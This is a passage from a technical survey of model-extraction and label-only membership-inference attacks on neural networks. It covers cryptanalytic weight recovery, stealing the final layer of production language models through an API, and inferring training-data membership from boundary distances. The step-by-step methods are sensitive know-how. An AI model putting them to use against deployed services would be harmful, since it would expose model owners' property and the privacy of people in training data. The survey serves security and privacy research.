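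According to Ito and colleagues, the tests of this sign method on trained networks used gradients and hidden states taken directly from the victim model, which a real attacker could not do. A later version worked from labels alone, but on an untrained network designed to make the signs easy to find. The network's weight vectors were at right angles to one another, and each neuron was active on about half of all inputs.

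### Neurons that almost never switch off

The polynomial bound also assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this assumption on 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They fed the networks Gaussian random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. In deeper layers, the most one-sided neurons stayed on or off for a larger share of inputs, and the chance of seeing them switch fell exponentially with depth.

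Neurons that are almost always active or almost always inactive produce few bends. When the researchers collected a million bends, the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. This value is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and 0.000002 for one that switches off once in a million inputs, so an attacker would find about 250,000 times fewer bends for the second neuron. If the rarest switches become exponentially rarer with depth, the number of queries needed to find them grows exponentially with depth. This trend appears in trained networks but is not proven for all of them. It still shows that the polynomial bound does not cover every network an attacker might meet.

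Leaving out a neuron that is almost always off does little harm to an attacker's recovery, because that neuron almost always outputs zero. A neuron that is almost always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, contributes to nearly every output. When they left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, the recovered weights pointed in slightly the wrong directions, and beyond a certain point collecting more bends barely helped. The error, measured as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true and recovered weights, shrank by a factor of 2.2 on MNIST and 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST each time the network's width doubled.

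The researchers also found a way round the problem. A neuron that never switches off passes its sum on unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. An attacker can recover the merged weights from bends in that layer. With several persistent neurons, the attacker gets only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs as long as none of the neurons switches off. In tests on layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, the recovered combinations matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10^-8.

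Suppose a network has n persistent and m dead neurons, and each departs from its usual state on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The copy is then correct on at least a fraction 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 15 such neurons and an ε of one in a million, it is correct on at least 99.9985% of inputs. This bound holds only for the distribution of inputs used to measure ε, and it assumes that the attacker locates every bend without error. For this reason, Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the Eurocrypt one as entirely theoretical.

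### Trained networks copied from labels alone

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. Their main advance was a way to find signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. On the active side of a bend, the boundary's normal includes the neuron's own weights, so it tends to point more strongly towards or away from them than on the inactive side.

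The attacker measures this with the squared cosine of the angle between the normal and the weights, after correcting for directions that many neurons share. In a layer of d neurons, and under several simplifying assumptions, the squared cosine averages about 6/d on the active side and 2/d on the inactive side. This difference of 4/d is hard to detect at a single bend, where the standard deviation is about 8.9/d. Averaging over 45 bends reduces the standard deviation to 1.3/d, a third of the difference, which is enough to identify most signs.

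In a test on layers of 128 neurons, this method got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while following the boundary got 337 right. The researchers corrected the four errors by checking which normals were combinations of other neurons' weights, as in the example above. Both methods worked from error-free weights.

In practice, errors in one layer carry over to the next, and bends from a later layer can pass the test for belonging to one neuron in the current layer. The attack therefore checks whether the boundary also bends elsewhere on the supposed neuron's switching surface. Some weights are hard to find because the neuron they come from is nearly always off when the target neuron switches. For these, the attack searches for more informative bends or uses the merged weights in the next layer.

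The victim networks had 784 inputs, ten classes and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. With each hidden neuron's weight vector scaled to length one, the largest error in the weights was about 0.00001. On 100,000 Gaussian inputs, the copies of the MNIST networks gave the same label as the victim 98.5% of the time with four hidden layers and 99.9% with six, and the copies of the Fashion-MNIST networks did so 100.0% and 99.7% of the time.

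These inputs are noise, with each pixel drawn independently and often negative. The researchers did not report agreement on pictures of digits or clothes, but the accuracy of the recovered weights suggests that it would also be high. It could be lower for the networks with six hidden layers, because their copies are missing three neurons for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, and a neuron that is nearly inactive on noise may respond to real digits. The copies with four hidden layers have all their neurons, so the 1.5% disagreement for MNIST probably comes from numerical error.

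Nearly all the queries went into collecting bends. The networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries each, and those with six took about 106 billion. At a thousand queries a second, that would be two months for a four-layer network and more than three years for a six-layer one. Both have around 14,000 parameters. Jagielski and colleagues needed about 150,000 queries for a network of similar size, but they had access to logits and needed to recover only one hidden layer.

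An attacker interested only in membership would have little reason to make this many queries. Even at 2,000 queries per image, a direct label-only attack on all 60,000 MNIST training images would take only 120 million. The additional queries recover weights equivalent to the victim's, apart from the missing neurons and the changes that labels do not reveal. The recovered weights would matter for an attack that needs true weights.

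### What the attacks assume

Both papers by Ito and colleagues rely on the same four assumptions:

- **Known architecture.** The attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.
- **Arbitrary inputs.** The victim accepts any real numbers. An image service that accepts only whole brightness levels from 0 to 255 would not let the attacker make the tiny changes needed to measure a normal accurately.
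- **High-precision arithmetic.** The victim's own rounding errors must be too small to blur the boundary or create false bends.
- **Fully connected ReLU layers.** Every neuron takes input from the whole preceding layer and has a sharp switching point. A network with smooth activation functions has no such bends.

All four favour the attacker. Work published between August and October 2026 relaxes the requirements on architecture and layer type but still depends on precise queries.

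### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Many also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. Pooling adds a new kind of bend, where a different output becomes the largest. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first attack on such networks that uses only labels. Since all positions share one kernel, the attacker can combine bends from different positions instead of collecting enough for each neuron separately.

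Researchers recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, in under 13 hours. These layers hold only about 2,600 parameters, and the experiment did not extend to the fully connected layers after them, which are also needed to reproduce the boundary.

Chen and colleagues also sped up the grouping of bends by neuron. The Eurocrypt attack compares bends in pairs with a slow calculation, which would have taken about 847 hours for 2,000 bends. The new method estimates a neuron's direction from each bend separately and then compares the estimates, which took about a minute. With faster grouping, they recovered weights up to sign for the first two layers of a trained network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and for 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. They also recovered most of the first two layers of a network with 3,072 inputs and layers of 256 neurons, but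 there they located the bends by reading the network's gradients directly.

The table shows how small the networks in these experiments are.

| Source | Victim | Access | Recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | Logits | Whole network | 1.2 million |
| Ito and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 16 | Labels | All neurons | 5.3 billion |
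| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | All but one to three neurons | 106 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Labels | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know a convolutional network's design. A convolutional neuron depends on only a small patch of its input, so the weights recovered from a bend are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch gives the size of the kernel, and the smallest distance between patches gives how far the kernel moves at each step. Patches cut off at the edge of the image show that the network pads the image with zeros. The number of distinct sets of kernel weights gives the number of kernels.

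This method needs no queries beyond those used to recover the weights. It identified the design of every network tested, from logits and from labels, but the networks tested with labels all had two convolutional layers with 5 by 5 kernels and the same kind of pooling, and differed only in the number of kernels. Liu and colleagues also tested a network whose three convolutional layers each had a different design, but only with logits.

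A third line of work combines partial recovery with training. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered some of the victim's weights and then trained the rest of the copy on the victim's labels. Their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the victims 56% and 58% of the time. On three measures, the copies did better than those made by training alone, but their agreement was far below the 94% that Jagielski and colleagues reached on the same kind of images using confidence scores and different networks.

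The recovery stage also used information that no outside attacker would have, including the victim's gradients, hidden activations and true weights. In one small network, it recovered 142 of 256 weight directions with access to the gap between the victim's logits, and only 24 without it. Biswas and colleagues also found that copies could agree closely with small victims despite having many wrong signs. High agreement on a set of test inputs therefore does not prove that an attacker has recovered the victim's weights.

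### What attackers have extracted from commercial services

In these experiments, the researchers used labels to copy networks they could run themselves. Extraction from commercial services has succeeded mainly when the model, or the part extracted, was simple and the service returned more than labels.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models hosted by Amazon and by the machine-learning company BigML. Logistic regression was the easiest target. If p is the confidence score for the positive class on input x, then ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. For a model with d input features, d + 1 suitable queries determine w and b, and therefore the whole boundary. Extracting a ten-class digit classifier from Amazon's service took 650 queries. They also extracted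 decision trees.

Researchers have extracted only the final layer of production language models. A language model assigns a logit to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of hidden values, and the final layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to produce the logits. If there are 50,000 tokens and 1,024 hidden values, every list of 50,000 logits is a combination of the same 1,024 columns of W. An attacker who collects enough lists finds that no more than 1,024 of them are independent, which reveals the number of hidden values. The lists also determine W, except for an unknown invertible matrix that mixes its columns.

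In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the number of hidden values in the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's interface did not return full lists of logits, but it gave probabilities for the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these features to reconstruct the lists.

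In the space of hidden values, the boundary between two next tokens is flat, and the final layer, W, gives its position up to the unknown mixing. But the extraction does not reveal the earlier layers, which determine where a prompt falls in that space. An attacker with only W therefore could not tell which token the model would choose for a new prompt without querying it again.

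## Membership inference from distance to the boundary

An attacker who only wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set can query the victim model about that record directly, without needing a copy of the model. If the victim returns confidence scores, one query may be enough. If it returns only hard labels, the attacker can use more queries to measure the record's distance from the decision boundary and use that distance in place of the score.

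### Attacks that read confidence scores

The simplest score-based attack classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold. The attacker sends the record to the victim, takes the score p for the record's true class and computes the loss, −ln p. A record with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one with a score of 0.70 has a loss of 0.36. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that the first record is a member and the second is not. An attacker who doesn't know the true class can apply a threshold to the highest score instead.

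The attacker has to choose the threshold without seeing the victim's training set. One option, described in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), is to query the victim with random or synthetic inputs, which are certainly not members, and set the threshold at a percentile of their distances to the boundary. A separate threshold for each class works better than a single one.

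The attacker can also train shadow models, which imitate the victim, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can see how its scores differ between members and non-members. They use this difference to set a threshold or to train a second classifier that predicts membership from a list of scores. According to *XposedMIA*, the first attack of this kind used several shadow models, and later work achieved similar results with one.

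A single threshold treats all records alike, although some are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, accounts for this difference. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it, and computes the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) of the true class in each. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. The membership score is the density of the victim model's value under the first distribution divided by its density under the second.

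Suppose an unusual photograph has average log-odds of 5 in models trained on it and 2 in other models, while an ordinary photograph has averages of 6.5 and 6. All four standard deviations are 1. If the victim model's log-odds for the unusual photograph are 4, a confidence of 0.982, the likelihood ratio is exp(−1/2)/exp(−2) = 4.5, which favours membership. If its log-odds for the ordinary photograph are 6, a confidence of 0.998, the ratio is exp(−1/8) = 0.88, slight evidence against membership. Ranking by confidence alone would wrongly make the ordinary photograph the likelier member.

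*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) argues that this kind of comparison removes the signal from examples that are easy for every model, leaving a signal concentrated near the decision boundary. The drawback is that the attacker has to train new models for each new record or batch of records, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*.

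### The correct-label baseline

An attacker who sees only labels and sends only the record itself learns nothing useful beyond whether the victim model classifies it correctly. The simplest label-only attack guesses that correctly classified records are members and misclassified ones are not. Researchers call it the gap attack because its accuracy depends on the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data.

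The attack is right about a member whenever the victim classifies it correctly, and right about a non-member whenever the victim gets it wrong. If half of the records are members, its accuracy is therefore

½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Li and colleagues attacked had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 75.6%, so the baseline scores 62.2%. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 classes, a network of the same design had a test accuracy of only 29.6%, and the baseline scores 85.2%.

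These figures make the baseline look more dangerous than it is. It can recognize non-members only when the victim misclassifies them, so its false-positive rate equals the victim's test accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, it labels 75.6% of non-members as members. A more elaborate label-only attack should therefore be judged by how much it improves on this baseline, not by how far it exceeds 50%.

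### Measuring the distance

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, both from 2020, improve on the baseline by measuring boundary distance. Both use HopSkipJump, an algorithm that researchers developed to find small changes that fool a classifier. It works as follows:

1. The attacker finds an input that the victim labels differently from the example, for instance by adding heavy random noise to the example.
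2. By repeated halving, the attacker finds a point on the boundary between this input and the example.
3. The attacker queries many slightly altered versions of the boundary point. The labels show which alterations cross the boundary, and averaging them gives an estimate of the boundary's normal.
4. The attacker steps off the boundary in that direction, away from the example's class, and halves the segment back to the example. This usually gives a boundary point closer to the example.
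5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out. If the final distance exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses that the example is a member.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* assigns a distance of zero to any example that the victim misclassifies, so its attack includes the baseline. It sets the threshold with a shadow model. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* generates 100 images of random pixels, measures their distances and takes a percentile as the threshold, so it needs neither a shadow model nor real data. Percentiles from 30 to 80 gave similar results.

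Another method uses fewer queries by skipping the search. The attacker adds random noise to the example many times and counts how often the label stays the same, which happens more often when the boundary is far away. If the features are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a customer bought each product, the attacker flips some of them at random instead.

The search does not always find the nearest part of the boundary. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) ran the search ten times on each of 200 CIFAR-10 photographs and 200 CIFAR-100 photographs. The standard deviation of the ten distances was more than a tenth of their average for 64 of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 118 of the CIFAR-100 photographs. The random starting point largely determines which class the search approaches, and another class may be closer.

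Xu solves this by starting one search from each class and dropping the searches whose distances shrink slowly. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs, this approach came within 10% of the shortest distance found by any method for 199 of them, compared with 107 for the usual search.

### Why members tend to lie further away

An example's distance to the decision boundary is roughly the difference between the network's two highest logits divided by the rate at which that difference shrinks as the input moves from the example towards the boundary. Training keeps raising the logit of the correct class even after the network classifies a member correctly, which widens the difference. Training can also increase the rate, so the member moves away from the boundary only if the difference grows by a larger factor than the rate does.

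*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* found that, in its most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the average distance to the boundary was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The paper also estimated certified radii, which are distances within which the label is guaranteed, with high probability, not to change. Members had a larger average radius in 23 of 24 models across four datasets, though the difference was often small (0.1036 against 0.1032 in one CIFAR-10 model). The exception was a face-recognition model, where the average was 0.0571 for members and 0.0607 for non-members.

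Members are further from the boundary on average, but Li and colleagues found that the distances of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members overlapped substantially, because non-members with easily learned features also lie far from the boundary. A clear photograph of a ship from outside the training set can be harder to push into another class than an odd photograph from the training set.

Training can also leave traces that distance does not capture. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 photographs and on copies shifted by up to five pixels. Adding the shifted copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the distance attack less accurate. But it made another attack more accurate, one that checks whether the model still labels a photograph correctly when it is shifted. The model had learned to recognize each training photograph in its shifted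 positions, which a search for the nearest boundary point does not test directly.

### Labels and scores compared

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* ran score-based and label-only attacks on the same victim models. The label-only attack measures boundary distance on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and robustness to noise on four others: Texas hospital records, shopping records (Purchase), records of places people visited (Location) and census data (Adult). The table gives the accuracy of each attack.

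| Dataset | Correct-label baseline | Confidence scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack was about as accurate as the attack that used scores, trailing by at most 3.7 points and leading on two datasets. On the image datasets, combining distance with the shifted-image test raised accuracy to 89.2% on CIFAR-100 and 58.7% on MNIST. But the baseline accounts for much of this accuracy. It reached 83.5% on CIFAR-100, which implies that the victim model was 67 points more accurate on its training photographs than on new ones, and measuring distance added only 4.5 points. On Adult, the label-only attack was no more accurate than the baseline.

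As in earlier work, the researchers deliberately used small training sets, which encourage overfitting. They also compared their attacks with a standard score attack, since the likelihood-ratio attack came later. The results therefore show that many labels can replace one reading of the scores, but not the best use of them.

The distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per example to match the score attack, and the combined attack needed about 12,500 to beat it. At the researchers' quoted price of 10 cents per thousand queries, the distance attack would cost about 25 cents per example. Testing 10,000 people would take 25 million queries and cost $2,500. With fewer than 300 queries, adding noise worked better than searching for the boundary.

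*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* also found that results levelled off after about 2,500 queries. With only 131 queries, the AUC was already 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. But even with an AUC this high, errors for individual samples can be large. In one example from Li and colleagues, a member's distance after 500 queries was measured as 0.43 and a non-member's as 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,000 queries the distances were 0.49 and 0.11, which reversed their order.

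### Why one threshold identifies few members

The overlap in distances matters most to an attacker who wants to avoid false positives. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, set the threshold of a distance attack on CIFAR-10 so high that it classified only 4.4% of photographs as members. Even then, 39% of those were non-members. Raising the threshold did not help much, because the photographs furthest from the boundary included many that any model would classify easily.

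Misclassified examples had also inflated earlier results. Xu compared ordinary test sets with filtered sets containing only photographs that the victim classified correctly. Across six models, the AUC of the distance attack ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 on the ordinary sets and from 0.63 to 0.73 on the filtered sets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified at most 0.4% of members on the filtered sets, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

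### Comparing an example with itself

The same difficulty had arisen in score-based attacks. The likelihood-ratio attack addressed it by estimating the score each record would have if it were not a member. Label-only attacks from 2023 onwards do something similar with distance to the boundary.

Xu uses the victim itself to estimate how far the photograph would be from the boundary if it were not a member. The attacker shifts the photograph by one pixel in each of four directions, measures the distance of each shifted copy and subtracts their average from the distance of the original. If the photograph is easy to classify, its shifted copies should be easy too, so the difference should be small unless the model was trained on the original. Together with the improved search, this method identified 1.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each test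 set had about 500 members, so these percentages correspond to seven and three photographs. The method would probably do worse against a victim trained on shifted images, because the copies would then resemble members too.

Peng and colleagues need only one query to the victim model. The attacker first trains surrogate models on other photographs, 12 models for CIFAR-10 and 18 for CIFAR-100. The attacker then uses some of the surrogates to work out how to alter the target photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, and gradually increases the alteration until the remaining surrogates' confidence in the correct class falls below a set level, such as 1%. Because the surrogates weren't trained on the target photograph, a victim that wasn't trained on it either will probably mislabel the altered version too. The attacker sends the altered photograph to the victim and guesses "member" if the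 victim still labels it correctly.

This tests whether the victim's boundary is further from the photograph, in one direction, than it would be for a non-member. On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier label-only attack identified 0.3%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the figures were 18.9% and 2.7%. Adjusting the alteration to each photograph was essential. When the researchers instead altered every CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, they identified 20.1% of members but also mistook 13% of non-members for members.

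The surrogates also have to resemble the victim. Peng and colleagues used ordinary surrogates to attack a victim trained to resist deliberate alterations to its inputs. The alterations were too small to change the correct labels of 52.7% of non-members, so the attack classified them as members. Training the surrogates the same way as the victim reduced this error rate to 0.7%, with 15.7% of members identified. An attacker who does not know how the developers trained the victim could therefore misclassify many non-members without noticing.

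The share of the attacker's membership claims that are correct also depends on how common members are among the candidates. At OSLO's CIFAR-100 true-positive rate of 6.7% and false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 98.5% of the claims are correct if half of the candidates are members, but only about 40% are correct if one candidate in 100 is a member.

*You Only Query Once* describes an earlier one-query attack, but Peng and colleagues point out that it can't be adjusted to produce fewer false positives at the expense of missing more members. Like the likelihood-ratio attack, it also requires shadow models trained with and without each target.

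DHAttack, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, measures distance in a fixed direction. The attacker moves the photograph towards a plain white image in, for example, 30 equal steps and counts the steps until the label changes. This takes at most 30 queries and avoids the unstable search for the nearest boundary point. The attacker then repeats the measurement on 256 shadow models that were not trained on the photograph and fits a normal distribution to the results. The membership score is the share of this distribution that lies below the victim model's distance. If the label changes after 18 steps on the victim model and after an average of 12 steps on the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 3, the score is 0.98.

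At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DHAttack identified between 1.6% and 2.9% of members on three CIFAR-10 victim models, using 30 to 50 queries per photograph. Five earlier label-only attacks identified at most 0.34%, some with thousands of queries. The improvement was hardly visible in the AUC. On one victim model, DHAttack's AUC was 0.719, slightly below the best earlier attack's 0.730, although DHAttack identified nearly five times as many members at the 0.1% false-positive rate.

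The shadow models account for most of the gain. When the attack used only one shadow model and scored by the difference in distance, the true-positive rate on that victim fell from 1.56% to 0.32%. The attacker also uses 20,000 initial queries to the victim to label the shadow models' training data, but the rate was still 1.38% without these queries.

DHAttack is much less effective when the victim overfits less. On one type of network, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 photographs reduced the true-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.96%. On a traffic-sign classifier with a 7-point gap between training and test accuracy, the rate was 0.16%, barely above chance. DHAttack's advantage over earlier attacks also nearly disappeared on data other than images. On the shopping records, it identified 0.34% of members, compared with 0.21% for the best earlier attack. Many features in these records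 can only be 0 or 1, so moving gradually towards a fixed point makes less sense.

By October 2026, other work was using DHAttack for comparison. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a version of it to represent what an attacker can learn from labels alone. Li and colleagues did not test OSLO, so it is unclear whether OSLO or DHAttack is stronger. Neither Xu, Peng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran a likelihood-ratio attack with confidence scores on the same victim models. Their results show that label-only attacks can identify some members with few false positives, but not how many more an attacker with scores would find.

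### Counterfactual explanations

Some services reveal the distance that a label-only attacker would otherwise have to measure. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar input that the model labels differently.

In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta define the closest counterfactual as the nearest input with a different label, so its distance from the original input is the boundary distance. They prove that, if the boundary is smooth, the line between the two inputs meets it at a right angle. A sphere centred on the original input and passing through the closest counterfactual touches the boundary there without crossing it, so the two surfaces share a tangent plane. The line is a radius of the sphere and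 is therefore perpendicular to that plane.

For the logistic classifier with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the closest counterfactual to (1, 2) is (0.28, 1.04), or a point just beyond it. The difference between the two inputs, (0.72, 0.96), has length 1.2 and points in the same direction as w. An attacker can therefore get both the distance to the boundary and its normal from one counterfactual, but would need many queries to estimate them from labels alone.

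*XposedMIA*, published in November 2026, uses such explanations for membership inference. The attacker requests one explanation for each record, measures how far the returned input is from the original and compares the distance with a threshold. The service performs the search, so its internal queries do not count toward the attacker's total. The attack worked best with Growing Spheres, an explanation method that samples random inputs at increasing distances until the label changes. The attack was 95.0% accurate on Purchase, 82.0% on Texas and 80.2% on Location, but no better than chance on Adult, where the victim model hardly overfitted.

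On *XposedMIA*'s victim models, the correct-label baseline scored 69.2% on Purchase, 65.2% on Texas and 66.1% on Location, so the explanations added 14 to 26 points. The paper reports only accuracy and AUC, not true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. Because the attack applies one threshold to all records, it may misclassify easy non-members as members, as earlier distance attacks do.

The attacker also needs some records whose membership they already know. About 30 members and 30 non-members were enough to set a stable threshold. An attacker might have such records after contributing data to the training set or finding part of it in a leak. Attacks that use shadow models do not need any known members.

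Even a failure to return an explanation can reveal information about membership. On the Texas data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members. The service searched only up to a certain distance, and members were more often farther than that from the decision boundary.

Other explanations reveal distance less directly. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the victim model's outputs near the input. An attacker can calculate the distance to this linear model's boundary with the same formula as for logistic regression. This attack was 85% accurate on Purchase, 71% on Location and 64% on Texas, where it was slightly below the baseline.

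The returned distance depends on the explanation method as well as on the victim model. *XposedMIA* tested two methods on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The first blurs parts of a photograph until the label changes. Members needed more blurring than non-members, as expected, and the attack using this method was 72% accurate. The second edits the photograph with a generative model. Members needed smaller changes than non-members with this method, and the attack was 84% accurate.

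A likely reason for the reversal is that the researchers had trained the generative model on 8,100 of the classifier's training photographs. The generative model could probably reproduce those photographs more faithfully than new ones, which would make the edited versions of members look closer to the originals. If so, much of the leak came from the explanation tool's training rather than the classifier's boundary.

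Dissanayake and Dutta note that services often offer counterfactuals only to people who receive an unfavourable decision. A bank that explains only its rejections would give an attacker the rejected applicants' distances to the boundary. For approved applicants, the attacker would still have to search for it with label queries.

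## Membership inference on an extracted copy

Testing membership on an extracted copy saves queries to the victim model. But it works only if the copy treats the victim's training examples differently from other examples, even though the attacker didn't train the copy on them.

### The transfer attack

The simplest attack of this kind is the transfer attack in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. The attacker collects images from the same source as the victim model's training set, has the victim label them, and trains a copy on the results. The victim returns only labels, but the copy gives confidence scores, so the attacker can test a photograph by checking whether the copy's loss on it is below a threshold.

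Against the most overfitted CIFAR-10 victim, the transfer attack reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the correct-label baseline. Because the baseline gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC equals its accuracy, so 0.815 implies that the victim was 63 percentage points more accurate on its training photographs than on new ones. The transfer attack also beat the baseline on traffic signs, but the two performed about equally on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of faces.

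The researchers attribute this difference to the number of images they had to train the copy. When they attacked a CIFAR-100 victim trained on 7,000 photographs, the AUC rose as they increased the attacker's collection from 5,000 photographs to 42,000. Few attackers would have six times as many private records as the victim's developers. The copy's design mattered less, and copies with 0.86 million to 4.86 million parameters all worked against a victim with 3.84 million.

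The copies also reproduced some of the difference in boundary distance. The researchers estimated certified radii (distances within which the label almost certainly stays the same) on 12 copies, using photographs that the copies had not been trained on. On 11 of the 12, the average radius was larger for the victim's members than for non-members. For the most overfitted CIFAR-10 victim, the averages were 0.181 for members and 0.091 for non-members, and on its copy they were 0.182 and 0.085. The copy could only have acquired this difference through the victim's labels.

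Some of the attack's success simply reflects classification errors on non-members. When the researchers plotted one copy's outputs, the correctly classified members and non-members lay much closer together than in the victim's outputs, while the misclassified non-members stood apart. The loss depends on the true class, so it is high for these misclassified photographs. The highest confidence score and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the scores are spread) do not depend on the true class, and both identified members less well than the loss did.

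### Extraction and membership inference in a loop

*MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses extraction and membership inference to improve each other. The attacker starts with a large pool of unlabelled images, sends the victim a first batch, trains a copy on the answers and builds a membership test. When the attacker retrains the copy, images that the test classifies as members count five times as much as the others. The attacker also runs the test on the copy to screen the rest of the pool, so the next batch consists of likely members. After the last batch, the attacker tests the whole pool without further queries and trains the copy once more, adding the images identified as members.

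On CIFAR-10, eight batches of 2,000 queries produced a copy with 94.07% fidelity. The same extraction method without the membership test reached 82.93%. The membership test's best precision was 84.13%, meaning that 84.13% of the images it classified as members were members. A direct attack that queried the victim about all 150,000 images in the pool had a precision of 75.25%.

These results relied on the victim returning the probabilities of all classes, not only labels. When it returned just the top class and its score, fidelity fell to 91.00%. The researchers did not test the case where it returned labels alone.

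The pool also contained all 50,000 of the victim's training images. The attacker therefore trained the copy on some of the images whose membership was in question, so the copy could carry traces of them that did not come from the victim. With no training images in the pool, fidelity was only 79.11%, compared with 76.30% for extraction without the membership test.

The other 100,000 images in the pool came from ImageNet, so a test could score well by telling CIFAR-10 pictures from ImageNet pictures, without detecting membership. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that the kind of image matters more than membership. They trained a victim on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and extracted it with each of three pools of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Fidelity rose by only about two points, from 90.32% when the pool contained none of the victim's training images to 91.29% when half of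 the pool came from them and 92.30% when all of it did.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Huawei's ModelArts, where they had trained a house-number classifier without knowing which architecture the service used. They used 7,000 queries to build a copy with 90.32% fidelity. Their membership test on the copy had a precision of 87.78% and found 91.77% of members. A direct attack on the victim did slightly better, at 87.83% and 92.38%, but cost ten times as much.

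### Non-members from another dataset

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, extracted copies from labels alone, using about 1,000 to 8,500 queries. They report that membership inference on these copies was 84% to 96% accurate, but in every test the members came from one dataset and the non-members from another.

One victim was a logistic regression for handwritten digits. A direct membership attack on it was 87.99% accurate when the non-members were handwritten letters and 98.02% accurate when they were CIFAR-10 photographs. The victim and its training set were the same in both cases. The ten-point difference came entirely from the choice of non-members, since photographs are easier than letters to tell from digits.

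The quality of the copy hardly affected the result either. A copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled only 56% of test photographs correctly, but membership inference on it was 90.40% accurate. A worse copy, made with a rival method, labelled 41% correctly, and membership inference on it was 90.08% accurate. Because the non-members in this test were again handwritten letters, these figures are poor evidence that a copy retains information about individual training examples.

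### A copy made from labels alone

Oksuz and colleagues tested the full sequence using only labels on three of the datasets from the direct attacks: Location, Purchase and Texas. They deliberately overfitted their victim models, which had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Accuracy was close to 100% on the training records but 51% to 65% on new ones.

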